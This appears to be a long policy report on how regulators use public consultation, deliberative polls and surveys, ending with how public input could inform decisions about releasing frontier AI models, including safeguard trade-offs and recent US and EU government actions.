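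Officials also have practical reasons to pay more attention to groups that might sue. According to EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, companies and large environmental groups write detailed comments partly to prepare for lawsuits, and the EPA tries to anticipate who will sue. The 200 people who attended a deliberative poll are unlikely to sue, so officials can end up giving their result less weight without deciding to.

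The regulator usually summarises the results itself, which lets it choose the most convenient figure or the most generous wording, as the fertility regulator did with its "broad support" for mitochondrial donation. A regulator can guard against this by announcing beforehand how it will use the results, publishing every answer and explaining any departure from what participants wanted. Hofweber and colleagues propose a similar duty for the AI advisory system they would like to build, under which a regulator that rejected the system's recommendation would have to publish its reasons.

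### Tucker's objection

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in his book *Unelected Power* (2018) that independent regulators should not make large value choices. He starts from the premise that every part of government eventually fails. When elected politicians fail, voters can replace them without losing faith in the system of government. But "you couldn't vote me out", he said in a talk recorded in Chatham House's *Unelected Power*, and when unelected officials fail badly, people can turn only against the system.

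Tucker argues that expertise does not justify giving regulators the final decision, because experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to ministers. Britain set interest rates in roughly this way until 1997. He thinks the good reason to insulate regulators from politics is to make policy commitments credible, which requires a goal that most people share and outsiders can monitor. Low inflation meets this test, but environmental policy does not because people disagree about its goal.

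Tucker limits this argument because almost every policy would benefit from more commitment, so it could otherwise justify handing everything to regulators. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he writes that citizens do not want independent agencies to make "big choices on distributional questions or basic values". Legislatures often leave agencies such choices by writing several vague goals into one statute. In BloombergQuint's *A Central Banker’s Plea for Less Power* (2018), he says that officials who trade those goals off are "basically deciding high policy". The American Interest's review of his book, *Unelected Power* (2018), similarly argues that when Congress delegates a conflict, it moves the conflict elsewhere rather than resolving it.

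If Tucker is right, a regulator that faces a large value choice should hand it back, and better public consultation would not change that. Voters did not authorise the 200 people in a deliberative poll to decide for them and cannot remove them if they decide badly. Good consultation could even do harm by making officials comfortable with a power they should have returned. Tucker accepts that ministers may make worse policy for a while, but he prefers this to an agency that Parliament has no time to oversee.

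A regulator can still consult the public on a question before returning it to Parliament. The fertility regulator did this with mitochondrial donation, and Parliament then made the law.

Tucker's objection concerns agencies insulated from both the legislature and the executive. He thought the United States had few of them even before *Slaughter* let the president dismiss FTC commissioners, and the objection applies less widely there now. It applies most strongly to the Federal Reserve and to regulators in Britain and the European Union.

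### Why regulators end up deciding anyway

Statutes leave gaps that somebody has to fill. Hofweber and colleagues note that the Clean Air Act sets broad goals, and that the EPA must trade health against economic cost in much of its work to meet them. Any limit on the solvent implies a price for preventing a cancer, and no parliament could debate every such limit. Tucker concedes that there is no neat line between politics and administration. He and defenders of regulators disagree about how large a choice must be before it goes back to the legislature, and he thinks only political debate can settle that question.

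Legislatures are also slow. Congress last overhauled the Clean Air Act in 1990. A regulator that sends a question back to the legislature may wait years for an answer or never get one.

The old rule stays in force in the meantime, so declining to decide is also a choice. If the regulator sent the solvent question to Parliament and Parliament did nothing for five years, the limit would stay at 10 micrograms. By the toxicologists' estimates, about 25 more people would get cancer than under a limit of 2. That choice would be harder to challenge because nobody would have announced a decision to accept those cancers.

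Tucker replies that politicians leave gaps because they know technocrats will fill them. Each time a regulator fills one, legislators have less reason to do their job. This is a plausible account of their incentives, but it does not follow that they would act if regulators stopped. A regulator could respect both arguments by setting a limit with an expiry date, then sending the legislature the value question along with the poll results. This would give legislators a deadline and give people some protection until then.

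### Argument after the decision

In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue that the power to challenge decisions protects the public better than any organised attempt to reach agreement. They are writing about companies that consult the public on their AI products, but much of their argument applies to regulators. They argue that people will always disagree about what the public interest requires, and that what it requires will change. A sponsor that runs a deliberation picks the agenda and decides what to do with the recommendations. By encouraging agreement, it may also hide the fact that some people were left out. A harm to a small group may not worry the majority.

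They would rather make sure that people can organise, appeal decisions to a separate body, and get information the decision-maker does not control. Officials have a reason to listen when they know someone can overturn their decision, whereas a workshop's sponsor can ignore its results with little consequence.

Earlier cases partly support this view. The Supreme Court suspended the EPA's smog plan after opponents went to court over a question the agency had left unanswered, and critics of the fertility regulator could dispute its claim of "broad support" only because it had published the unfavourable figures. But the people who contest decisions are self-selected, as they are in open consultations. Industry and law firms are the best at organising, and Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that public interest groups struggle to pay for challenges. A successful challenge can also expose an error without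 showing how many people share the challenger's values. Contest therefore works better as a check on a regulator that has already measured public opinion than as a substitute for measuring it.

### How often comments change rules

Nearly all the evidence that covers many regulatory decisions comes from open consultations in the United States. Scholars have long disagreed about what these consultations achieve. According to *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021), some regard notice and comment as "largely window-dressing" for a decision already made, while others think comments inform the rules even though too few kinds of people take part.

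Agencies give the most favourable account of how much public comments influence their rules. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Rulemaking* (2020) surveyed 52 programme offices at 10 agencies, and almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. An office could truthfully say this even if only a tiny share of comments had mattered, and few offices would want to say that comments had changed nothing.

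Researchers who studied particular kinds of comment found less influence. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* describes a study by Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers University. Requests for clearer wording led to changes more than half the time, and requests for a different policy did so significantly less often. Agencies answered legal objections at length but rarely changed policy because of them. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* covers about 1,000 letter-writing campaigns on 21 EPA rules proposed between 2012 and 2016. The EPA responded to most of the comments, but the campaigns did not change the substance of the final rules.

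An agency's reply to a comment is a good guide to whether the comment had any effect, although Spangher and colleagues could link only about 18% of comments to a reply. When an agency said it agreed with a comment on a clause it rewrote or added, the comment's wording appeared in the final rule 74% of the time, compared with less than 3% when the agency disagreed or merely acknowledged the comment.

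Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) broke EPA proposals into single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and matched these to 70,075 comments. Commenters had addressed only 684 of the 12,243 obligations. The agency revised 69.0% of those that drew five or more commenters and 51.5% of the rest, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when obligations were compared within the same rulemaking. By their figures, the EPA revised about 6,300 obligations in all, so at least 89% of its revisions were to obligations that no matched comment had addressed.

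Whether commenters opposed or supported an obligation made no clear difference to whether the agency revised it. The agency revised 62.3% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter. This is what one would expect if officials treat comments as evidence rather than votes, though some obligations had both opponents and supporters.

Fan and Yao may have missed some of the most influential comments. More than half of comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, which is how many organisations submit their detailed arguments, and the study could include only a sample of these. Researchers also disagree about how much rules change at all. Fan and Yao's software classed fewer than 2% of obligations as dropped, but Spangher and colleagues' counts imply that agencies dropped about 43% of proposed clauses. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory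 Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* reports even less continuity. These estimates depend heavily on when software treats a reworded clause as the same clause. In a manual check, Fan and Yao's software agreed with human readers only slightly more often than chance on whether a change was editorial or substantive.

What happens to advice from dialogues and deliberative polls is much harder to count. OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* lists 733 deliberative processes held between 1979 and 2023, but the list does not show what governments did afterwards. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2017) called systematic study of the question rare. Their own project followed proposals from 39 participatory processes in 25 Spanish municipalities (Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith), but municipal leaders, unlike regulators, face elections. Single cases such as the Texas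 electricity polls probably make the record look better than it is, since Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* warns that researchers who are also advocates tend to publish the successes.

### How people judge an agency that consults

Consulting the public may also change how people see the regulator. The American legal scholars Brian Feinstein and Daniel Walters tested this in two experiments, reported in *Valuing Administrative Democracy*. In the first, 4,050 people, split evenly between Trump and Harris voters, read that the Federal Aviation Administration was considering raising the retirement age for airline pilots from 65 to 75. Each person read one of nine randomly assigned descriptions of how the agency would decide, then rated the agency from 1 to 7 on eight questions, including how legitimate, fair and trustworthy it was.

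| How the agency would decide | Average rating | Gain over no outside input |
|---|---|---|
| No outside input | 4.42 | |
| Ordinary comment | 4.57 | 0.15 |
| Panel of ordinary people | 4.76 | 0.34 |
| Panel of ordinary people, then comment | 4.82 | 0.40 |
| Comment with outreach to groups likely to be missed | 4.88 | 0.46 |
| Stakeholder group | 4.88 | 0.46 |
| Stakeholder group, then comment | 5.05 | 0.63 |

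In the stakeholder group, airline executives, union leaders, safety advocates and passengers tried to agree on a proposal with a mediator's help. This process, combined with a comment period, raised ratings by about half a standard deviation, a substantial effect for a few sentences of text. The ordinary comment procedure, which American law requires, produced a gain small enough that it might have been chance. Trump and Harris voters responded similarly.

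Consultation takes time, so the second experiment also varied the delay. Each of 1,800 people made six choices between two randomly assembled procedures, which would add between 4 and 102 months to the decision. People chose procedures with a stakeholder group 61.5% of the time, those with a panel of ordinary people 48.0% of the time, and those with drafting by agency staff alone 40.3% of the time. They disliked long delays but would accept them for consultation. They preferred the stakeholder group to quick drafting by staff alone until the delay reached a point between 51 and 102 months, and the panel of ordinary people until about 25 months. Even when public comment with outreach took 102 months (eight and a half years), they preferred it to a four-month process without comment.

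These figures probably overstate how patient people really are. Participants had nothing at stake in the pilots' retirement age, and people waiting for a safer water supply might be less patient. Two thirds of those in the first experiment were college graduates, and all had signed up to an online research platform. Feinstein and Walters acknowledge that most people never hear how an agency reached its decision, so the effect may be much weaker in ordinary life than when researchers describe the procedure.

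### Being trusted and being right

Feinstein and Walters measured sociological legitimacy, the public's belief that officials use their power in a justified way. People who hold this belief tend to accept decisions they disagree with. Legitimacy differs from accuracy, which is whether the regulator has correctly learned what the public values.

In the experiments, consultation made participants more confident that the agency shared their values and would make a sound decision, even though they never learned what the commenters or panels had said or what the agency finally decided. A regulator could gain the same confidence from a consultation whose results were distorted by a slanted briefing, provided that nobody noticed. It could also learn a great deal from an excellent random survey without becoming any more trusted, if few people heard of the survey.

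The method people trust most may be the wrong one for learning what the public values. A group of airline executives and union leaders is a poorer guide to those values than a well-chosen panel of ordinary people, but people rated it higher. The panel of ordinary people produced no statistically significant gain on the single question of how legitimate the decision-making process was, with or without a comment period.

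A regulator that ignores the public's advice can lose the trust it gained by asking. Feinstein and Walters cite European experiments in which people saw a government as less legitimate after it rejected a citizens' panel's recommendations, although giving reasons restored some of its legitimacy. Officials who care mainly about trust therefore have a motive to ask only questions whose answers they expect to follow.

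To check whether it has understood the public correctly, a regulator has to compare its result with another measure of the same question, as the evaluators of *GM Nation?* did. Asking participants whether the debate was fair would not have shown how far the answers on its forms differed from those in a representative survey.

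## What the public has been asked about AI so far

Since 2023, companies, universities and governments have asked the public many questions about AI through deliberative polls, surveys and open consultations. Nearly all concern how an AI product should behave once people have it, or what rules should apply when software helps decide who gets a job or a loan. No published deliberative poll or public dialogue appears to have asked whether, when or to whom a company should release a highly capable model.

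### A national deliberation on one state's law

In October 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, held a deliberative poll on proposals from a Colorado law. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, and that the lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people. The lab needed control groups more than the Texas utilities had, because AI is in the news every week and news coverage, as well as deliberation, can change opinions.

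The poll's Colorado sample was too small to reliably detect differences of less than about 15 points between Coloradans and other Americans.

The law, which Colorado passed in 2024, covered AI systems that make, or play a substantial part in making, a "consequential decision" about someone (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). It required the companies that develop or use these systems to avoid discrimination, among other duties. The poll's participants discussed AI at work, in healthcare and in housing, along with consumers' rights and companies' legal responsibilities. Because the law deals with software that makes predictions about people and not with generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, the poll left out most of what frontier developers sell.

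Colorado then rewrote the law through negotiation among interested parties, in which the poll's 254 participants had no formal part. In 2026 a working group that included rights and labour groups agreed unanimously on a new framework, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). The governor, Jared Polis, promised to support it, and by July the state had narrowed its law.

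### The forums that companies sponsor

Stanford's lab has also run deliberative polls on AI with companies that sell it. *Navigating the Future of AI* and *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), both from the lab's parent centre, CDDRL, describe two polls held with Meta. Two more followed in November 2025.

| Forum | Companies | People | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meta | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should interact with people |
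| 2024 | Meta | Nearly 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How proactive and human-like AI agents should be |
| November 2025 | Meta | 319 in the United States | AI glasses |
| November 2025 | Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal | 503 in India and the United States | AI agents |

At the six-company Industry-Wide Forum, participants discussed how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. AI agents are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, for example by booking a trip. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of them for complex medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if a person had to approve the final step. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred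 an agent that asks about their culture to one that guesses it from their location or language.

These findings are useful to designers, but Meta's summary gives no percentages, so a reader can't tell whether 55% or 95% of participants wanted the final say. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has said more companies would join a 2026 forum with a wider scope. No results from that forum appear to have come out by early December.

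AI glasses have a camera and an assistant that can record or interpret what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the glasses forum (2026) gives the full figures.

| Statement | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after | Average score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses should always be processing and decide alone what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% | 3.1, 2.4 |
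| The glasses should choose what to capture but ask first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% | 5.6, 5.6 |
| The wearer should control when the glasses process and capture | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% | 7.9, 8.6 |
| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | 48.8% | 46.4% | 4.1, 4.3 |
| There should be no rules on using them in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 64.5% | 4.2, 3.2 |
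| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use them there | 62.7% | 80.4% | 20.6% | 8.5% | 6.5, 7.8 |

The percentages are easy to misread because between 7% and 15% of participants had no opinion on these statements beforehand, and fewer than 5% had none afterwards. As people make up their minds, support and opposition can both rise. Support for glasses that ask first rose by almost five points, but opposition rose by nearly as much, and the average score did not change. Support for government rules rose by seven points, but the change in the average score was small enough to be due to chance. The shift against glasses that record without being prompted, and against having no rules, was much larger than chance could explain.

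The participants rejected having no rules in public, but also rejected letting governments or companies write them. Two thirds thought wearers should decide for themselves, guided by social norms. According to the lab's account of the discussions, many participants doubted the government's motives and competence, and some thought anyone who misused the glasses should answer for it. Participants may have wanted penalties for misuse instead of permission in advance, which would make their answers less contradictory, but the questionnaire did not offer that choice.

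### What developers asked about their models' behaviour

Anthropic trains its model Claude on a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, ran the best-known project on how a model should behave. They collected principles from roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. According to the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, this model gave less biased answers in some areas than the standard one, whose principles Anthropic had written itself.

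That result is encouraging, but it concerns the quality of the answers. Anthropic kept for itself the separate decision of whether the public's principles would govern the product. In January 2026 it published a new constitution written by a small internal team, with contributions from outside experts and from the model itself. Landemore points out that the tens of millions of people who use Claude had no part in drafting it.

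In 2025 Anthropic also had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews took place in one week. Despite its size, the exercise included only people who already used Claude, so it left out people who avoid AI or who worry about what others do with it.

OpenAI started a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI in 2023 and chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to design ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never grew to anything close to the scale the company's reach could support. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) tested a process in which software finds points of agreement in large online discussions and a language model drafts policy clauses from them. Experts and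 the public then revise the draft before a final vote. This process makes it easier to write a policy that people support, but a company can still choose not to adopt it.

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a recurring survey in many countries. In the sixth round, described in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, the project asked more than a thousand people about AI agents. About eight in ten wanted an agent to ask permission in high-stakes situations, such as handling money or suggesting medical treatment, even if that made it slower. Among people who use AI at work every day, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes a mistake. Nearly half of all respondents wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the companies that build AI mainly responsible.

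A reader who commented on these findings could not find out how the project had chosen its respondents, which limits how much we can rely on the percentages. It should still worry officials that people trusted family doctors most and AI chatbots second, and rated elected representatives and civil servants among the lowest. If people distrust officials this much, their answers about who should control AI also reflect what they think of the government.

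### Who sets the agenda and who must act on the answer

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purpose, design and outcomes of projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned, and compares them with the wider aims of deliberative democracy. The Industry-Wide Forum can be examined in the same way.

The forum's purpose was partly commercial. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, which supports public deliberation, lists its aims as showing companies what users want, helping them win trust and legitimacy with users, and working towards industry standards. A company selling an AI agent needs to know what would make customers comfortable, but a regulator also has to consider people who will never be customers, such as someone whose job the agent replaces.

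The industry also set the agenda. Before the event, Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* announced that the companies would gather feedback on questions the industry was already considering. Both guiding questions assume that people will use agents. Participants could ask for safeguards, but nobody asked them whether companies should delay agents until the safeguards worked.

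According to Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI*, outside groups checked the briefing materials for balance, and some of their members sat on the expert panels. The groups included the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, academics from two Indian institutions, and the Collective Intelligence Project. The Collective Intelligence Project had already announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it was joining the companies in convening the forum, so it was checking the fairness of an event it was helping to run. One reader replied to the announcement that users already distrusted the organisations the project had chosen as partners. The Texas utilities went further than outside review by putting opposing interests on the committee that approved the briefing.

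Meta describes the forum as a way for companies to understand what people expect. Neither Meta's summary nor Stanford's announcement commits a company to follow the results or to explain why if it doesn't, which is the weakness Cohen and Suzor identified in company consultations.

Some critics object to the whole approach. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that AI companies have funded research that defines democracy as deliberation among randomly selected people, which is only one part of a healthy democracy. In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, the political theorist Ugur Aytac proposes giving boards of randomly chosen citizens the authority to govern the algorithms of large platforms, which he thinks would restrain companies without giving governments too much control. Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) take a middle position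 in *Toward Democracy Levels for AI*. They welcome pilots such as Anthropic's public constitution and the forums run by Meta, where two of the eight authors worked. They also propose a scale for how far an organisation has let public processes govern it.

The organisers reply that companies are making these decisions anyway. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues that because large technology companies lead the field, ordinary people's concerns risk losing out to competition and profit unless somebody asks about them. Landemore adds that no government can reach as many people as the companies can, and she wants their chatbots to start a worldwide consultation on what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. She concedes that the models are not neutral and that the results would have limited legitimacy, and she thinks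 governments must supply official standing, public money and a commitment to act.

The organisers' case is strongest for choices that a company would otherwise make alone, such as whether an agent should ask before it spends money. The glasses forum also shows that participants don't simply endorse the sponsor's products. After deliberating, they were much more hostile to glasses that record on their own, and fewer wanted a world without rules.

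In all ten national samples from Meta's forums since 2023, more people thought that AI had a positive effect on their lives after deliberating than before. The increase ranged from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. People may have learned about unfamiliar uses of AI, but the briefing materials could also have leaned in its favour. A control group can't rule this out, because its members never see the materials. The most direct test would be to give half the groups a briefing written by the companies' critics.

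Americans became less positive about AI between the 2023 and 2025 forums. Before deliberating, 49.8% of the 2023 sample saw AI as having a positive effect on their lives, compared with 38.2% of the 2025 sample. After deliberation, the figures were 54.4% and 47.2%, a fall of 7.2 points, although the lab's text gives it as 9.7. In *What Do We Want From AI?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, John Nelson argues that opinions about a new technology change quickly while the values behind them stay fairly steady, and that considered opinions are less likely to shift. The smaller fall after deliberation fits this argument but is weak evidence for it, because with samples of 300 to 400 people, chance alone could produce a gap of about seven points between two forums.

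### Three governments ask for comments

Governments have mostly relied on open consultations. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three of them, in the United States, Australia and Colombia. The American one came closest to the question of release. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecoms policy, asked for comments on AI models with openly available weights. Publishing weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is the most complete kind of release because anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and alter it, and the developer can't take them back.

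The consultation lasted just over five weeks and drew 326 comments.

| Who commented | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Companies | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks, universities and research groups | 25 | 8% |
| Non-profits | 17 | 5% |
| Trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Others | 4 | 1% |

Individuals outnumbered companies by eight to one in the NTIA's consultation, but Aaronson and Moreno found that most of those who commented already had a stake in the debate over open and closed models. A third of the individuals were anonymous, and these anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models. The NTIA also made it hard for others to take part by asking nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Most people answered only a few, and some seemed confused.

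The NTIA published its report in July 2024. The report mentioned that the agency had sought comments but did not show how they had affected its conclusions. American agencies must answer significant comments on a proposed rule, but the NTIA had only issued a request for information, so no court could make it explain how it had used the comments.

Between June and August 2023, Australia received 510 submissions on a discussion paper about responsible AI. It also held a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables for about 200. The government's reply in January 2024 linked the submissions to particular measures, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards. Colombia allowed nine days for comments on its AI roadmap and received 73, more than half of them from academics. Six days later it published the final roadmap, which had the same structure as the draft.

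Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive, which seems harsh on Australia. They also criticise all three because less than 1% of the population replied, but a larger group of volunteers can be just as unrepresentative. Their better criticism is that officials seldom told people what happened to their comments.

Taiwan's government has worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on its "alignment assemblies", which Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley?* dates to 2023. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* also lists a Taiwanese deliberative poll. The poll was about how AI could help keep information reliable, not which AI systems companies may release.

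### The nearest questions to release

Surveys have come closer than any deliberation to asking the public whether new AI programs should need permission before release. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 American adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation in the summer of 2025, which gave them a short briefing with arguments on both sides. Under one proposal, new AI programs would have to pass tests run by the government or an approved third party before general use, and a program that failed would not get approval. The proposal was supported by 79% of respondents, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents.

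The first argument for testing convinced 83% of respondents and the first argument against it convinced 60%, so at least 43% must have found both convincing. The strong support for testing therefore came partly from people who also saw merit in the case against it.

Even so, the result is weak evidence of what the public thinks about frontier models. The proposal applied to programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or whose medical treatment an insurer covers. The tests would check for legal compliance, good professional practice, privacy, security and bias, but not for a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. The briefing mentioned experts who fear that advanced AI could escape human control, and stated that long-term concerns would be covered later, but the only later proposal on such a subject was a treaty on autonomous weapons.

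The survey also gave no figures for how much testing would slow development or raise costs, though one opposing argument was that it would do both. The 79% therefore doesn't distinguish respondents who would accept a two-week delay from those who would accept two years. Before presenting the arguments, the survey made a comparison with testing new drugs, which may have made approval seem normal. The respondents came from online panels that anyone can join, though the researchers used several checks to remove bots.

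In 2026 the programme's researchers repeated the approach in competitive states and congressional districts. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly all of them, at least two thirds of both Democrats and Republicans supported every AI proposal, including one to regulate large-scale AI programs. According to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, voters in battleground areas also overwhelmingly favoured a new federal AI agency and a government-designed test to ensure that models are safe. A regulator could take this as support for a test, but it would still have to find out how safe people want a model to be before it passes, and who they think should have access to one that fails.

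Campaigners have begun to ask the public who should decide AI's future. A September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters found agreement across party lines that the American public should decide, not Silicon Valley billionaires (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whose unsuccessful run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. If the question offered roughly that choice, its wording made the result likely. Half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast, yet they ranked it last of 13 issues they cared about.

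## Which tools could inform decisions about releasing frontier AI models

Developers mostly decide for themselves when to release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), though governments have begun to step in. Neither the United States nor the European Union has given the decision to an independent regulator, so anyone choosing a tool now is choosing it partly for a regulator that does not exist yet.

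### Who decides now

The company that trains a model runs most of the tests, designs the safeguards and picks the launch date. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a safety accord with the White House. In December each agreed to hire an outside auditor by the 31st and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

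President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary way for companies to show models to the government early. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

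Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff, from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

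At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law behind it. The think tank consistently criticizes the administration, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

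Outsiders could judge these claims better if they could read the testing framework that officials finalised in August. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's article, could not tell in October which models it covers (*The Many Open Questions*). Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that a White House task force has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology, but that its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

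The European Union has clearer legal powers. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

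The AI Office is a department of the Commission, which also proposes EU laws and negotiates trade with the countries where most frontier developers have their headquarters. The Office lacks the separate legal protection that EU law gives national energy regulators. Congress could set up an American commission to decide on releases, but since *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its members. The commission would also need a new statute or an existing one that fits. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system, because the June order cites no law that allows one.

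### What a release decision contains

"Should the company release this model?" is several questions, and a regulator would need public input on only some of them.

| Part of the decision | Typical question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | How much does the model help a novice make a weapon? | Facts |
| Acceptable risk | How small must the chance of a disaster be? | Values |
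| Access | Who may use the dangerous abilities? | Facts about who can keep them safe, and values about fairness |
| Safeguards | How much usefulness should people give up for protection? | Values, once testers have measured both |
| Weights | May anyone download the model and alter it? | Facts about misuse, and values about irreversible steps |
| Withdrawal | What evidence justifies taking the model back? | Values about which mistake is worse |

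Anthropic had to answer all of these questions in November 2026, when it released one underlying model as two products. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

Safeguards like Fable's can let dangerous questions through or refuse honest ones. Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions a day, and 100 come from people who intend harm. A loose filter stops 90 of the 100 and wrongly refuses 1% of the honest questions, or about 10,000. A strict one stops 99 but refuses 5%, or about 50,000. The strict filter therefore refuses about 4,400 more honest questions for each extra dangerous one it stops. Testers can estimate these numbers, though attackers may find methods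 testers did not try. Whether stopping more dangerous questions justifies refusing more honest ones is a value question, like whether preventing a cancer justifies the cost in the solvent case.

Restricting Mythos to vetted organisations raises a question of fairness as well as safety. A hospital laboratory can apply, but a volunteer who looks for flaws in widely used software may not belong to an organisation. The restriction might still be sensible, because organisations are easier to check than individuals. The public could reasonably have views on how much unfairness to accept in exchange for easier checks.

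Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a company cannot undo a decision to publish a model's weights, which sets it apart from other release decisions. Anthropic could withdraw its models in June because it keeps their weights private. A government would have few legal means of stopping American companies from publishing weights. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left a narrow path for federal regulation.

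Some of the riskiest uses of frontier AI models happen without a release. Theo Bearman of the think tank IAPS points out that companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before the public gets them, and may never release some of them. He wants the NSA to review internal models as well as released ones. His colleagues want the NSA's tests to cover biological, chemical and nuclear dangers as well as cyberattacks. A regulator that consulted the public only on releases would not learn what people think about internal use.

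### Four constraints on asking the public

The solvent regulator can take a year to decide, publish its evidence and count cancer cases. A regulator deciding whether a frontier model can be released would usually have a few weeks and evidence it could not publish. The worst potential harms would never have happened before, and many of the people affected would live in other countries.

An ordinary American comment period could use up the June order's whole 30-day window. The South Korean committee on the reactors took three months, which is fast for a deliberative poll, and NICE's 2023 dialogue spread its workshops over two months. A regulator that began recruiting participants on the day a company submitted a model would therefore either finish too late or hold up every launch. Holding up a launch may be right, but the regulator should then justify the delay on its merits, not delay simply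 because a consultation is unfinished.

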